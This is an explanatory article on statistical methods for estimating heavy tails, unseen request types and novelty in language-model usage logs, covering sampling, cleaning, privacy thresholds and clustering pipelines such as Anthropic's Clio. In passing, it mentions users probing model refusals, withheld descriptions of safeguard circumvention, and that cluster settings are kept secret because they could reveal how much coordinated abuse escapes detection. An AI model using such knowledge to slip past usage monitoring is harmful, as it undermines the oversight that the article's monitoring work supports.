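# Measuring heavy tails and novelty in the requests people send to language models

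## What it means for request traffic to be heavy-tailed or novel

A request log is a company's record of what people send to its language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers often say that such logs have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of request, like fixing code or rewording an email, come up all the time, and a very large number of unusual ones come up once or twice. The statistical methods that can check this are much older than language models. Zoologists needed them to count species, linguists to count words, and cryptologists to count cipher keys (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*).

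The long tail matters to developers because they base a design argument on it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the company writes its public rules for model behavior, says that real usage contains a "long tail of contexts and edge cases" that appear only at scale, and that no training process can cover everything. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", whereas good judgment can adapt to novel ones. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* concludes that models have to apply broad principles across many novel situations rather than follow specific rules mechanically.

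Applied to a log of requests, "requests are too varied to anticipate" could mean that no small set of kinds accounts for most of the traffic, that the next request has a good chance of being of a kind nobody has seen, that a great many kinds remain unseen, or that new kinds keep arriving as traffic grows. Any of these can be true without the others. None of them implies that existing rules fail to cover the requests, since a request can be the first of its kind and still fall under an existing rule. Askell and Carlsmith write that the vast majority of Claude's interactions are everyday tasks, such as coding and writing, in which the document's priorities do not conflict. This is compatible with their remark about unanticipated situations only because the two statements concern different quantities.

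### Requests, types and counts

A request is one unit of use, which the analyst must define as a single message, a whole conversation, or an agent session in which a model works through many steps of one task. A type is a group of requests that the analyst counts as the same kind of situation under a stated rule, and granularity is how finely that rule divides requests. "Fix a bug" is one type under a coarse rule but hundreds under a rule that separates requests by programming language and error message.

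Here is an invented log of 20 requests, grouped by a fairly coarse rule.

| Type | Frequency count |
| --- | --- |
| Fix a bug in Python code | 7 |
| Reword an email | 5 |
| Summarize a document | 3 |
| Translate a menu | 2 |
| Identify an old coin from a description | 1 |
| Dispute a parking fine | 1 |
| Plan a funeral for a parrot | 1 |

A type's frequency count is the number of requests that belong to it. A type with a count of one is a singleton. The number of singletons is f1, the number of types with a count of two is f2, and so on. This log has f1 = 3 and f2 = 1. Most methods for reasoning about unseen types use only the numbers f1, f2, f3 and ignore the labels, so the parrot counts only as one more singleton.

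The methods also assume that requests are sampled independently from a fixed distribution. "Fixed" means that each type's probability stays the same while the log accumulates. "Independent" means that knowing the earlier requests doesn't help predict the next one. Ben-Hamou and colleagues picture balls thrown at an infinite row of urns, one per type, where the chance of landing in a given urn is the same on every throw, wherever the earlier balls went. They grant that this may seem unrealistic for words, because a word depends on the words before it, but defend it as a simple case on which a more sophisticated account can build. Request logs violate the assumption more plainly. Someone who pastes the same odd question four times turns a singleton into a type with a count of four, which breaks independence, and a software release or an election changes the probabilities, which is called drift.

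### Four quantities that people confuse

Concentration is the share of traffic from the most common request types, and calculating it requires only the counts. In the small log, the top two types account for 12 of 20 requests, or 60%.

Unseen mass, which statisticians call "missing mass", is the probability that the next request belongs to a type absent from the sample. It can't be calculated directly from the counts, because every absent type has an observed frequency of zero. If the true probability p of each type were known, the expected unseen mass after n requests would be the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all types (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011, *The Missing Mass Problem*). Each term multiplies the chance that the next request is of that type by the chance that none of the first n were.

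The number of unseen types can be infinite even when the unseen mass is negligible. Take a distribution in which the first type has half the probability, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on forever. After 1,000 requests, the formula gives an expected unseen mass of about 0.14%, so types not yet seen would come up about once in 700 requests. "No rulebook can list every situation" is still true of this traffic, because it has infinitely many types.

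The accumulation curve shows how quickly new types appear by plotting the number of distinct types found against the number of requests examined. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) considers how many unseen types a further m requests would bring. When m = 1, the expected number equals the unseen mass, since one request brings either one new type or none. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022), the usual estimate of the number of new types likewise reduces to the usual estimate of unseen mass when m = 1.

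The unseen mass is the chance that the next request is of a new type, but it doesn't determine how many new types a longer run of requests will bring. Suppose the unseen mass is 10%. If a single type holds all of it, the next thousand requests will almost certainly bring only one new type. If a thousand equally likely types share it, those requests will bring about 95.

The novelty rate at a given sample size is the share of new requests that belong to no type seen before. Its expected value is the unseen mass at that size if the distribution stays fixed. The novelty rate counts requests, whereas the accumulation curve counts types. If 20 of the next 100 requests are about one newly launched product and the other 80 are familiar, the novelty rate against the old log is 20% and the number of new types is one.

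The share of requests that belong to the most common type can reveal little about how the rest are distributed. For example, in two invented distributions, traffic A and traffic B, one type has half the probability. Traffic A divides the remainder among five types with 10% each, while traffic B divides it among 50 types with 1% each.

| | Traffic A | Traffic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the most common type | 50% | 50% |
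| Types in existence | 6 | 51 |
| Expected unseen mass after 20 requests | 6% | 41% |
| Expected number of unseen types after 20 requests | 0.6 | 41 |
| Expected new types in the next 20 requests | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Expected unseen mass after 100 requests | 0.001% | 18% |

An analyst who compared only the leading type would think the two were identical. The combined share of the six largest types differs (100% against 55%), so a measure of concentration that includes more types gives some information. But any such measure stops at some rank, and the unseen mass depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the types below that rank.

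In both columns the unseen mass shrinks as requests accumulate. Berend and Kontorovich show that under independent sampling from a fixed distribution it always shrinks to zero, even with infinitely many types. They also show that it can shrink arbitrarily slowly. For any sequence of values falling to zero, some distribution has an expected unseen mass that stays above that sequence throughout. So for traffic without drift, the claim that no amount of data covers everything is a claim about how slowly the unseen mass shrinks, which has to be measured.

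Rarely seen types could also trouble a developer, since a type with two examples in the training data may fare little better than a type with none. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) define the blind-spot mass as the probability of all types with fewer than some threshold number of examples. At a threshold of one, this is the unseen mass. They estimate that types with fewer than five examples hold about 95% of the probability, both in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and in finely divided readings from wearable sensors. They did not study language-model requests. They also treated observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which gives a type with no examples a probability of zero. The 95% therefore covers only types seen between one and four times and does not measure the chance of meeting something new.

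Their other result, that blind-spot mass depends on how finely the data are grouped, applies to any log. In a public set of sensor data, they split 14 activities by sensor tilt, which gave 44 types, and then by intensity of movement, which gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose with the finer divisions, although the data had not changed. A figure for unseen or rare types therefore can't be interpreted without the grouping rule that produced it.

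### Heavy tails and the two ends of the plot

Traffic has a heavy tail when rare types together hold a large share of the probability and popularity falls more slowly than exponentially. The halving distribution above falls exponentially because each type is half as likely as the one before. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) builds its light-tailed examples from a distribution of this kind.

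The heavier the tail, the more slowly the share of singletons (items that appear only once) falls as a sample grows. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) derive the rate for power laws, a heavy-tailed family in which the item of rank i has probability proportional to 1/i^α. The share of singletons in a sample of m items falls in proportion to m^(1/α − 1). Ten times as much data therefore cuts the share by more than half when α is 1.5, but by only about a fifth when α is 1.1. For word frequencies, they measured an α of about 1 in Wikipedia articles and in stories, and 1.5 in programming solutions. Requests grouped into types may behave quite differently from words.

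"Tail" has a second meaning, which refers to the opposite end of the data. In a plot of counts with the types ranked from most to least popular, the tail on the right consists of the rare types, which in the log of 20 requests are the coin, the parking fine and the parrot. People mean this tail when they talk about edge cases. But a statistician studying the same log will often plot a histogram instead, with the size of the count on the horizontal axis and the number of types with that count on the vertical axis. The singletons are then grouped on the left, and the tail on the right is Python debugging.

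City sizes are the standard illustration. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman uses "long tail to the right" to describe the few very large cities in a histogram of American city populations. Altmann (2024) notes in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* that large cities form the tail of the distribution of city sizes, while small cities form the tail when cities are plotted by rank. For an exact power law, both plots follow power laws, and each exponent can be calculated from the other. Other shapes have no simple conversion between the two plots.

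A histogram of counts can have a heavy tail even when the rare types carry very little weight. Altmann gives the example of Brazil's 5,565 municipalities, where 8% of the population lives in the smaller half and 50% lives in the largest 202. Similarly, a heavy tail in the counts from a request log may show only that a few types are extremely popular, not that edge cases dominate the traffic.

### An example log and the order of work

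The worked calculations from here on use an invented log of 10,000 requests. Its grouping rule produces 2,500 types, with f1 = 1,500, f2 = 300 and f3 = 140. The ten largest types contain 800 requests in total. Subtraction gives the remaining rows.

| Types in the example log | Number of types | Requests | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen once | 1,500 | 1,500 | 15% |
| Seen twice | 300 | 600 | 6% |
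| Seen three times | 140 | 420 | 4.2% |
| Seen four or more times, outside the ten largest | 550 | 6,680 | 66.8% |
| Ten largest | 10 | 800 | 8% |
| All | 2,500 | 10,000 | 100% |

Concentration is low in this log, with the ten most common types accounting for 8% of requests. Singletons, the types that occur only once, make up 60% of types but only 15% of requests. Most requests are therefore of a type that recurs, even though most types do not. The 15% is also the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next request is of a type not yet seen.

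The work on a real log goes in this order:

1. Sample requests from the traffic, after fixing the unit and the period.
2. Group them into types under a written rule.
3. Describe the counts, including the concentration and the shape of the tail.
4. Estimate the unseen mass.
5. Project how many new types further traffic would bring.
6. Infer what the numbers imply about uncovered situations, meaning requests that a stated set of rules, tests or training examples does not deal with.

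A mistake in an early step affects every later one, and grouping leaves the most room for mistakes. People cannot sort millions of conversations by hand, so analysts use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, so an analyst can treat each text as a point in space and measure similarity as distance. "My train was cancelled, can I get my money back?" should land close to "refund for rail delay" although the two share almost no words.

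*Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find uses of its models that nobody had thought to look for. The system extracts features such as the topic from each conversation, turns them into embeddings, and groups nearby points with k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a chosen number of centers. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy. The distance between points depends on what the embedding network learned to treat as similar, which may not be what matters for the answer. For example, a question about the safe dose of a painkiller for a child can be very close to the same question about a dog, even though the two need different answers.

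## Choosing and cleaning a sample of requests

Estimates about rare requests are easier to distort than estimates about common ones. Deleting a random tenth of a company's log barely changes the share of coding requests. A filter that deletes the oddest-looking tenth also changes that share only a little, but it may remove most of the singletons, the requests that appear only once, which provide the evidence about requests not yet seen.

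To estimate the unseen mass, an analyst needs a sample in which every request in the traffic had an equal, or at least known, chance of selection. The analyst also needs complete counts of how often each request appears in the sample, including those that appear only once. Each request needs a date and a scrambled account identifier so that the analyst can check for drift and see which requests came from the same person.

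A random sample can miss types of request that are in the full log, or make them look rarer than they are. In a 1% sample, a type with 100 requests in the full log has about a 37% chance of being absent and about the same chance of appearing exactly once. A type that appears only once in the sample can therefore be fairly ordinary. Finding very rare types takes many requests. A log of 10,000 requests has less than a one-in-ten chance of containing a type that makes up one request in 100,000, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000 requests.

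### Who is in the available logs

Companies' own logs come closest to real traffic, but the published analyses leave out large parts of it. For its figures on general use, *Clio* sampled a million conversations at random from about a week of October 2024 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. It excluded business customers, organizations whose agreements bar data retention, and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude, was even narrower at first. Deep Ganguli, who led the research team, told Axios that the team had kept only conversations about work (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025).

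Requests also vary with the day of the week and the time of year, so a one-week sample can be unrepresentative. When Anthropic began sampling continuously in 2026, it found that personal use rose from about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample from May would make some of those questions look rarer than they are over the whole year.

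Outside researchers mostly rely on public datasets. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. The largest release, WildChat-4.8M, has about 3.2 million conversations despite its name. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from 210,479 users of a demonstration page and of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. Both attract unusual requests. When Anthropic ran Clio on them, it found many WildChat users asking for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and many attempts in LMSYS-Chat-1M to test what the models would refuse.

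Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, searched the Internet Archive for share links and collected 142,808 conversations that people had published through them. These users did not know that researchers would read their conversations, so they had no reason to behave differently. But they chose what to share, and presumably few people publish a dull or embarrassing conversation. Coverage is also uneven, with 102,740 conversations from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude.

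Donated histories avoid that choice. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 crowdworkers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. The histories include all the dull conversations, but the participants do small paid jobs online, many are students, and a smaller share hold salaried office jobs than in the general population.

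Logs from coding agents, programs that read and change files on a user's computer, are the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a sample of about 250,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, which the company analyzed for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The sample includes only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, so it leaves out programmers on an employer's account. Anthropic chose a sampling period that spans the release of a new model, which suits a before-and-after comparison. The unseen mass would have to be estimated separately for the periods before and after the release, because the estimate assumes a fixed distribution.

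Most of these sources also redact personal information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, a 2026 paper, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, counted placeholders for names in 28% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and placeholders of several kinds in half of ShareChat. Replacing names can merge different types of request. For example, a request for rumors about a senator and one for rumors about a neighbor may become the same text, although a model should probably treat them differently.

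Suh and Chang's main experiment suggests that reweighting a public dataset until its topics match a company's traffic would not be enough to correct it. They trained a classifier to tell which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages with the telltale placeholders deleted. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for guessing. When they matched pairs of datasets on topic, purpose, style of follow-up and length, the classifier still picked the right one of the two 75% to 83% of the time.

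### Bing Copilot and WildChat compared

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made the most direct comparison between a public dataset and a company's log. They used 2024 conversations from the English-language interface of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. To follow people from roughly their first conversation, they excluded anyone who had used it between January and March, then drew two samples from April to September. The first contained about 1,000 conversations from each day, for a total of 175,061. The second contained all the conversations of about 250 people for each number of active days from one to 49, plus a group with 50 or more, which came to 812,650 conversations from 11,905 users.

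They ran the same analysis on WildChat-4.8M, using scrambled internet addresses in place of accounts. To remove shared networks, they dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. This removed fewer than 0.2% of addresses but about a fifth of the conversations. A language model then assigned each conversation in both datasets one of nine intents and one of 30 subject areas.

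WildChat users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its lighter ones, but didn't match them. Hicke and Tomlinson measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For intents, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from Copilot users active on ten days or fewer and 0.26 from those active on 26 days or more. For subject areas, the figures were 0.28 and 0.19. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Travel was less common in WildChat, at 0.6% compared with 3.2% in Copilot.

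The mix of intents also shifted over time, and not in the same way.

| Share of conversations, start to end of period | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% to 49.2% | 32.2% to 16.6% |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7% to 19.2% | 22.7% to 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% to 11.6% | 22.8% to 55.3% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% to 1.7% | almost none |

The Copilot data cover six months, while the WildChat data run from March 2023 to the end of August 2024. Even in six months, the share of text generation on Copilot nearly doubled.

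Copilot's drift came mostly from new users, who behaved differently from the start, while individual users changed very little. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did find that individuals changed in one kind of use. Among 449 donors, the share of conversations that mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between a person's first three active months and their last three. These donors' histories were much longer, with a median of 20 months between the two periods, so habits may change too slowly to show up in half a year.

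The WildChat results for individual users are unreliable because a whole household can share an internet address, and one person's phone can use several. Comparing the two datasets as a whole doesn't require identifying users, but the differences may partly reflect processing, since likely bots had already been removed from the Copilot data. Neither Copilot sample, as it stands, would give the unseen mass for all Copilot traffic, because the daily sample underweights busy days and omits established users, and the other deliberately overrepresents heavy users.

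### Automated templates

Hicke and Tomlinson stopped their main WildChat analysis at September 2024 because the later data contain huge spikes in requests from scripts. They called a conversation templated if its first 500 characters also opened at least 99 others. By that definition, WildChat-4.8M has 774 templates, which make up 39% of the dataset. The ten most common account for over 15%. The most common, instructions for a chatbot persona in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, appears 200,698 times. The second most common is a request for Midjourney prompts and is the only one of the ten that did not arrive mainly in the later spikes.

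A template can make a log look more repetitive or more varied than it is, depending on how requests are grouped. One template in WildChat asks for a text in Russian about a film or series, and a script fills in the title. Grouping requests by task would put all 33,691 of these in one type, while grouping them by subject would create a new type for nearly every title. Suppose a script like this adds 2,500 requests to the example log of 10,000.

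| | Example log | Script forms one type | Each script request forms its own type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 10,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Share of the ten most common types | 8% | about 26% | 6.4% |
| Singletons | 1,500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Singletons as a share of requests | 15% | 12% | 32% |

The Good–Turing estimate in the last row either falls to 12% or more than doubles, to 32%, even though the people who sent the other 10,000 requests behaved the same way.

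It is safest to report templated traffic separately from other traffic. Claims about what people ask should exclude scripts, but claims about everything a model has to handle should include them. Separating the two is not easy because the 500-character rule misses short templates. Removing everything the rule caught shrank WildChat's late spikes by more than half but did not eliminate them. The number of distinct addresses also spiked, so counting addresses would not have exposed the scripts.

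### Several requests from one person

One person's requests tend to resemble each other. Someone writing a thesis on medieval drainage will ask about it for months. So 10,000 requests from 500 people carry less information than 10,000 requests from 10,000 people.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much precision is lost when a sample with several requests per user is used to estimate a simple share, such as the share of coding requests. If each user sends m requests, and ρ is the correlation between two requests from the same user, then n requests give about as precise an estimate as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 10,000 requests from 500 users, m is 20. At a modest ρ of 0.1, those requests are equivalent to about 3,450 independent ones. If each user sent either only coding requests or none, ρ would be 1 and they would be equivalent to 500.

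In the donated ChatGPT histories from Pakistan, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's. A gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the 29,451 conversations were independent, but they came from 206 people, 50 of them women. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accounted for this, the error bars on the gap included zero.

The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen request per user. This removes the dependence between requests from the same user, but it discards most of the data and gives a person who sends one request a year the same weight as one who sends thousands. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over a conversation, used this as a check and found that its main averages barely changed. Counts of rare types are less stable than averages, so the check needs repeating for them.

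Another remedy is to keep all the data but count the users who sent each type instead of the requests. Suppose the example log came from 500 people who sent 20 requests each. Suppose also that 200 of the 300 types seen twice came from one person asking twice, that 50 of the 140 types seen three times came from one person asking three times, and that every type seen more than three times had several users. The types with only one user then account for 1,500 + 400 + 150 = 2,050 requests, or 20.5% of the log. This is the share of requests that would look new if the analyst removed each person in turn and compared their requests with everybody else's. It estimates the chance that a request from a new user is of an unseen type. The ordinary estimate of 15% is too low for that purpose because it counts drainage as a recurring topic even if the same person asked about it both times.

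The analyst can compute error bars by resampling whole users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella drew users at random with replacement, kept all of each user's conversations, recalculated the result, and repeated this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. This works well for shares, such as the share of coursework, but it undercounts singletons. Some users enter a resample twice, which turns their singletons into types with a count of two, and others don't enter at all. Only about 550 of the example log's 1,500 singletons would remain singletons in a typical resample, and the types that drop to a count of one would not make up the difference. Leaving out one group of users at a time avoids this problem because no request is counted twice.

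### Two cleaning steps that destroy the evidence

Removing duplicates is routine in machine learning, usually for good reason. Suh and Chang removed them within and across their datasets because a classifier tested on a conversation it had seen in training would get it right without learning anything. But deduplication also erases the frequency counts. If seven people paste the same Python error and the analyst keeps one copy, a common type becomes a singleton. In the extreme case, cleaning leaves one request per type. The example log then shrinks to 2,500 requests, all singletons, and the estimated unseen mass is 100%.

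An analyst should delete a duplicate only when it is a second record of the same event, such as a conversation that appears in two releases of WildChat. Identical texts from different people are separate requests and should stay in the sample. When one person sends the same text repeatedly, counting users per type instead of requests keeps the repeats from inflating the count.

Privacy thresholds cause the opposite error. To avoid exposing individuals, Clio discards any group of conversations that falls below a minimum number of accounts or conversations, though Anthropic's paper on Clio does not give the minimums. For the Economic Index, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) included a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for a later release gives minimums of 200 conversations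 per country and 100 per region. It also lists a "not_classified" category for conversations that the privacy filter removed or the classifier could not place.

A threshold of 15 conversations sets f1 through f14 to zero. In the example log it would remove at least 1,940 of the 2,500 types and a quarter of the requests, and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass would drop from 15% to zero. The "not_classified" total can't restore these counts, because it gives the number of conversations but not the number of types among them. The data still include the shares of the most common tasks, so they can support claims about concentration.

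The problem is likely to get worse. In the 2026 research program that included METR, Anthropic dropped small groups or merged them with others, so some published groups combine unrelated activities. Staff also withheld descriptions of how users got around the model's safeguards. After outside privacy testers linked one group to a particular open-source tool, the company said it would substantially raise the minimum group sizes. The numbers f1, f2 and f3 contain no text, so a company could protect privacy and keep the evidence by calculating them before it applies the minimums and publishing only the totals.

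### Message, conversation or session

The choice of unit can change the counts as much as any cleaning step. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

Counting messages instead of conversations can make the same traffic look much more concentrated. Suppose a log has ten chat conversations, each about a blog post on a different subject, with one opening request and 12 follow-ups asking for revisions. If the unit is the conversation, the log has ten requests, all singletons. If the unit is the message, it has 130 requests, of which 120 belong to the type "revise the draft", and singletons drop from 100% of requests to about 8%. In ten Claude Code sessions with one prompt each, the two units would give the same counts.

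Single messages are also incomplete. Without the earlier turns, "Now do it for my daughter" could refer to writing a birthday card or calculating a dose of ibuprofen. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* found that more than 40% of the elements of a user's request appeared only in earlier turns.

Whole conversations have the reverse problem, because one conversation can contain several requests. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but its system assigns each conversation to a single group. A strange question at the end of a long coding conversation would probably count as coding. For some analyses, Anthropic also sampled Claude's individual replies and then kept the conversations they came from, which made long conversations more likely to be selected than short ones.

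With agents, the prompt may be a poor guide to what the model will face. "Clean up this project" is a common request, but halfway through the session the agent may find the only copy of someone's wedding photos in a folder named "temp". To test the claim that rules can't anticipate the situations a model meets, it may be better to sample individual decisions within sessions, which a log of prompts does not record.

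### What to state about a sample

Anyone who publishes an estimate about rare requests should state:

- the products, customers, languages and dates that the sample covers, and who is missing
- whether the sampling picked users, conversations, messages or model replies, and with what probabilities
- the unit of a request, and the treatment of conversations with several topics
- the number of requests, the number of users, and the share of requests from the most active users
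- how the analyst identified users and scripts, and how much of the traffic is templated
- every deletion, redaction and merger, with the number of requests it affected
- any minimum group size, and whether f1, f2 and f3 date from before or after its application

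## Grouping requests into types

Once the sample is clean, the analyst has to group the requests into types, and every frequency count depends on the grouping rule. In most published analyses of request logs, the analysts turn each request, or a summary of it, into an embedding, sometimes reduce the number of dimensions, cluster the points, name the clusters, and check a sample of the results. Anthropic has described the settings of its system, Clio, in unusual detail.

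### Clio step by step

Clio first has a small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answer a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. The answer must be in English, no longer than two sentences, and free of names and other proper nouns. Clio embeds only this answer, so anything the answer omits can't affect the grouping. Asking about the user's style of prompting instead would put the same conversations into different groups.

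One example in *Clio* comes from WildChat. A user pasted a question about which of several issues the American colonists did *not* have with England, followed by "(1 Point)". The summary describes a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies, and the conversation ended up in a cluster for answering or creating multiple-choice questions on history and politics. The "(1 Point)" suggests that someone was taking a graded test, but the summary leaves it out, and the cluster also covers people who write such questions. This grouping is fine for counting popular subjects, but a developer who wants the model to treat a student taking an exam differently from a teacher preparing one would need two types.

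The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 converts each summary into 768 numbers, and k-means divides the resulting points into k clusters. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset and sometimes uses many thousands. It doesn't publish the values, because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse could go undetected by Clio without forming its own cluster. The paper's cost estimate assumes about 100 conversations per cluster, so a run on 100,000 conversations would have 1,000 clusters and cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries.

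A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart. It also builds the hierarchy by proposing broader categories for neighboring clusters and assigning each cluster to one of them.

Clio clusters the points in all 768 dimensions and uses UMAP only for drawing a two-dimensional map for analysts. UMAP compresses points into fewer dimensions while trying to keep near neighbors together. Other pipelines apply it before clustering because some clustering algorithms work poorly in hundreds of dimensions. This is risky in a study of rare requests, because UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors even when they are far away. An isolated request can therefore end up beside a group it has little to do with.

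Anthropic checked the steps separately. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main failures were summaries of long conversations that left out some of the requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

In a test of the whole pipeline, Claude generated 19,476 conversations in 20 known categories. Clio summarized and clustered them without seeing the categories, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful or unethical subjects, it categorized 84% correctly.

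These checks are better for describing common uses than for counting rare ones. A reviewer who asks whether a conversation fits its cluster's title will approve a very strange request if the title is broad enough. Reviewers did not ask whether any clusters should have been merged. The 20 invented categories averaged almost 1,000 conversations each, so the test couldn't show what happens to a kind of request that occurs once. None of the checks repeated the clustering with a different random seed or embedding model.

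Even a 3% error rate, which is 300 requests in the example log, can matter for the singleton count. If all 300 were one-off requests that the algorithm had wrongly placed in common types, the correct number of singletons would be 1,800 instead of 1,500, and the estimated unseen mass would be 18% instead of 15%.

### What different grouping rules can show

The number of clusters that a set of requests is sorted into depends heavily on the method and its settings. In 2024, the team behind Chatbot Arena sorted its users' prompts into 600 clusters. Researchers who studied WildChat sorted it into 60. The difference doesn't mean that people bring ten times as many kinds of request to Chatbot Arena.

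| Grouping rule | What determines the number of types | Where an unusual request goes | What the result can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k-means | The analyst's choice of k | The nearest type | Shares of broad uses |
| HDBSCAN | The data and a minimum cluster size | Noise | The existence of large, distinct groups |
| Distance threshold | The data and the threshold | A new type | Counts of singletons and new types at that threshold |
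| Fixed taxonomy | Whoever wrote the categories | "Other", or a broad category | Comparisons between periods or datasets |

The k-means algorithm starts with k centers, often placed at random. It assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. A request unlike anything else in the log still goes to the nearest center. If the analyst keeps the centers fixed and adds new requests, each one is assigned to an existing type, so the novelty rate is always zero.

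Rerunning k-means on a larger log doesn't solve the problem. If k stays at 500, the accumulation curve is flat at 500 types. If the analyst keeps an average of 100 conversations per cluster, ten times as many conversations produce ten times as many clusters, and the curve is a straight line no matter what people asked. *Clio* describes conversations as a continuous range without clear gaps, and k-means as a surprisingly good way to mark out neighborhoods within it. It does not claim that its clusters are natural kinds. On this view, the number of types is largely the analyst's choice.

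Analysts who merge clusters afterwards still have to choose how many types to keep. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied donated ChatGPT histories by embedding the first ten exchanges of each conversation and running k-means with k = 500 for each country. They then merged the resulting narrow groups by similarity, using a tree diagram of the mergers to decide where to stop, with a target of about 50 topics. This produced 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan. Pakistan had the most topics despite having the fewest conversations, but this is poor evidence that its users are more varied, because the researchers chose each country's stopping point separately. They also left 5% to 9% of conversations without a topic. These were typically very short or off-topic, or contained several languages or a lot of code, and they may include some of the most unusual requests.

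HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together in dense regions, rather than dividing up the whole space. It raises the required density step by step and records how the groups split. It keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities and have at least a minimum number of members, and it labels the remaining points "noise". The analyst doesn't set the number of clusters directly, so a large new use can appear as a cluster that nobody planned for, but a single new request can't because every cluster must reach the minimum size.

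With a distance threshold, a request joins an existing type if it is close enough to that type and otherwise starts a new one. This is the only one of the four rules designed to let a single odd request form its own type, which the standard estimates of unseen mass need. The analyst still has to decide what a request must be close to. If closeness to any member is enough, a chain of small steps can connect very different requests, from birthday cakes to wedding cakes to wedding contracts to divorce. Comparing each request with one representative of each type prevents such chains, but then the result can depend on the order the requests arrive in.

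A fixed taxonomy is a list of categories that someone wrote before looking at the new data. It makes comparisons easy because the categories stay the same, but it has no category for a new type of request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between software developers and coding agents from more than 700 public projects. It used a language model to label each prompt with one of seven purposes, such as debugging or writing tests, or as "other". The model labeled 31.5% of prompts "other", a larger share than for any of the seven purposes.

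A large "other" category does not show that the requests are novel. The model in SWE-chat classified each prompt without the conversation before it, so a prompt such as "yes, do the second one" would count as "other". Some prompts in this category may be unusual, but many are probably ordinary replies that make no sense alone.

A taxonomy can also hide novel or local uses by placing them in categories that seem to fit. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied OpenAI's 24-category taxonomy to the conversations they had clustered. They note that its "Practical Guidance" category does not distinguish a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. Clustering identified health and wellness as the largest topic in both India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), and showed that religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. A taxonomy that hides uses this common can also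 hide a type that occurs once.

### Requests that fit no cluster

Baumann and colleagues also clustered their prompts with HDBSCAN. They kept only English prompts, removed pasted code and exact duplicates, and excluded prompts with fewer than 30 or more than 1,500 characters. This left about 62,700 of the dataset's 229,000 prompts. They embedded these with the model Clio uses, reduced the embeddings from 768 to 20 dimensions with UMAP, and set the minimum cluster size to 520.

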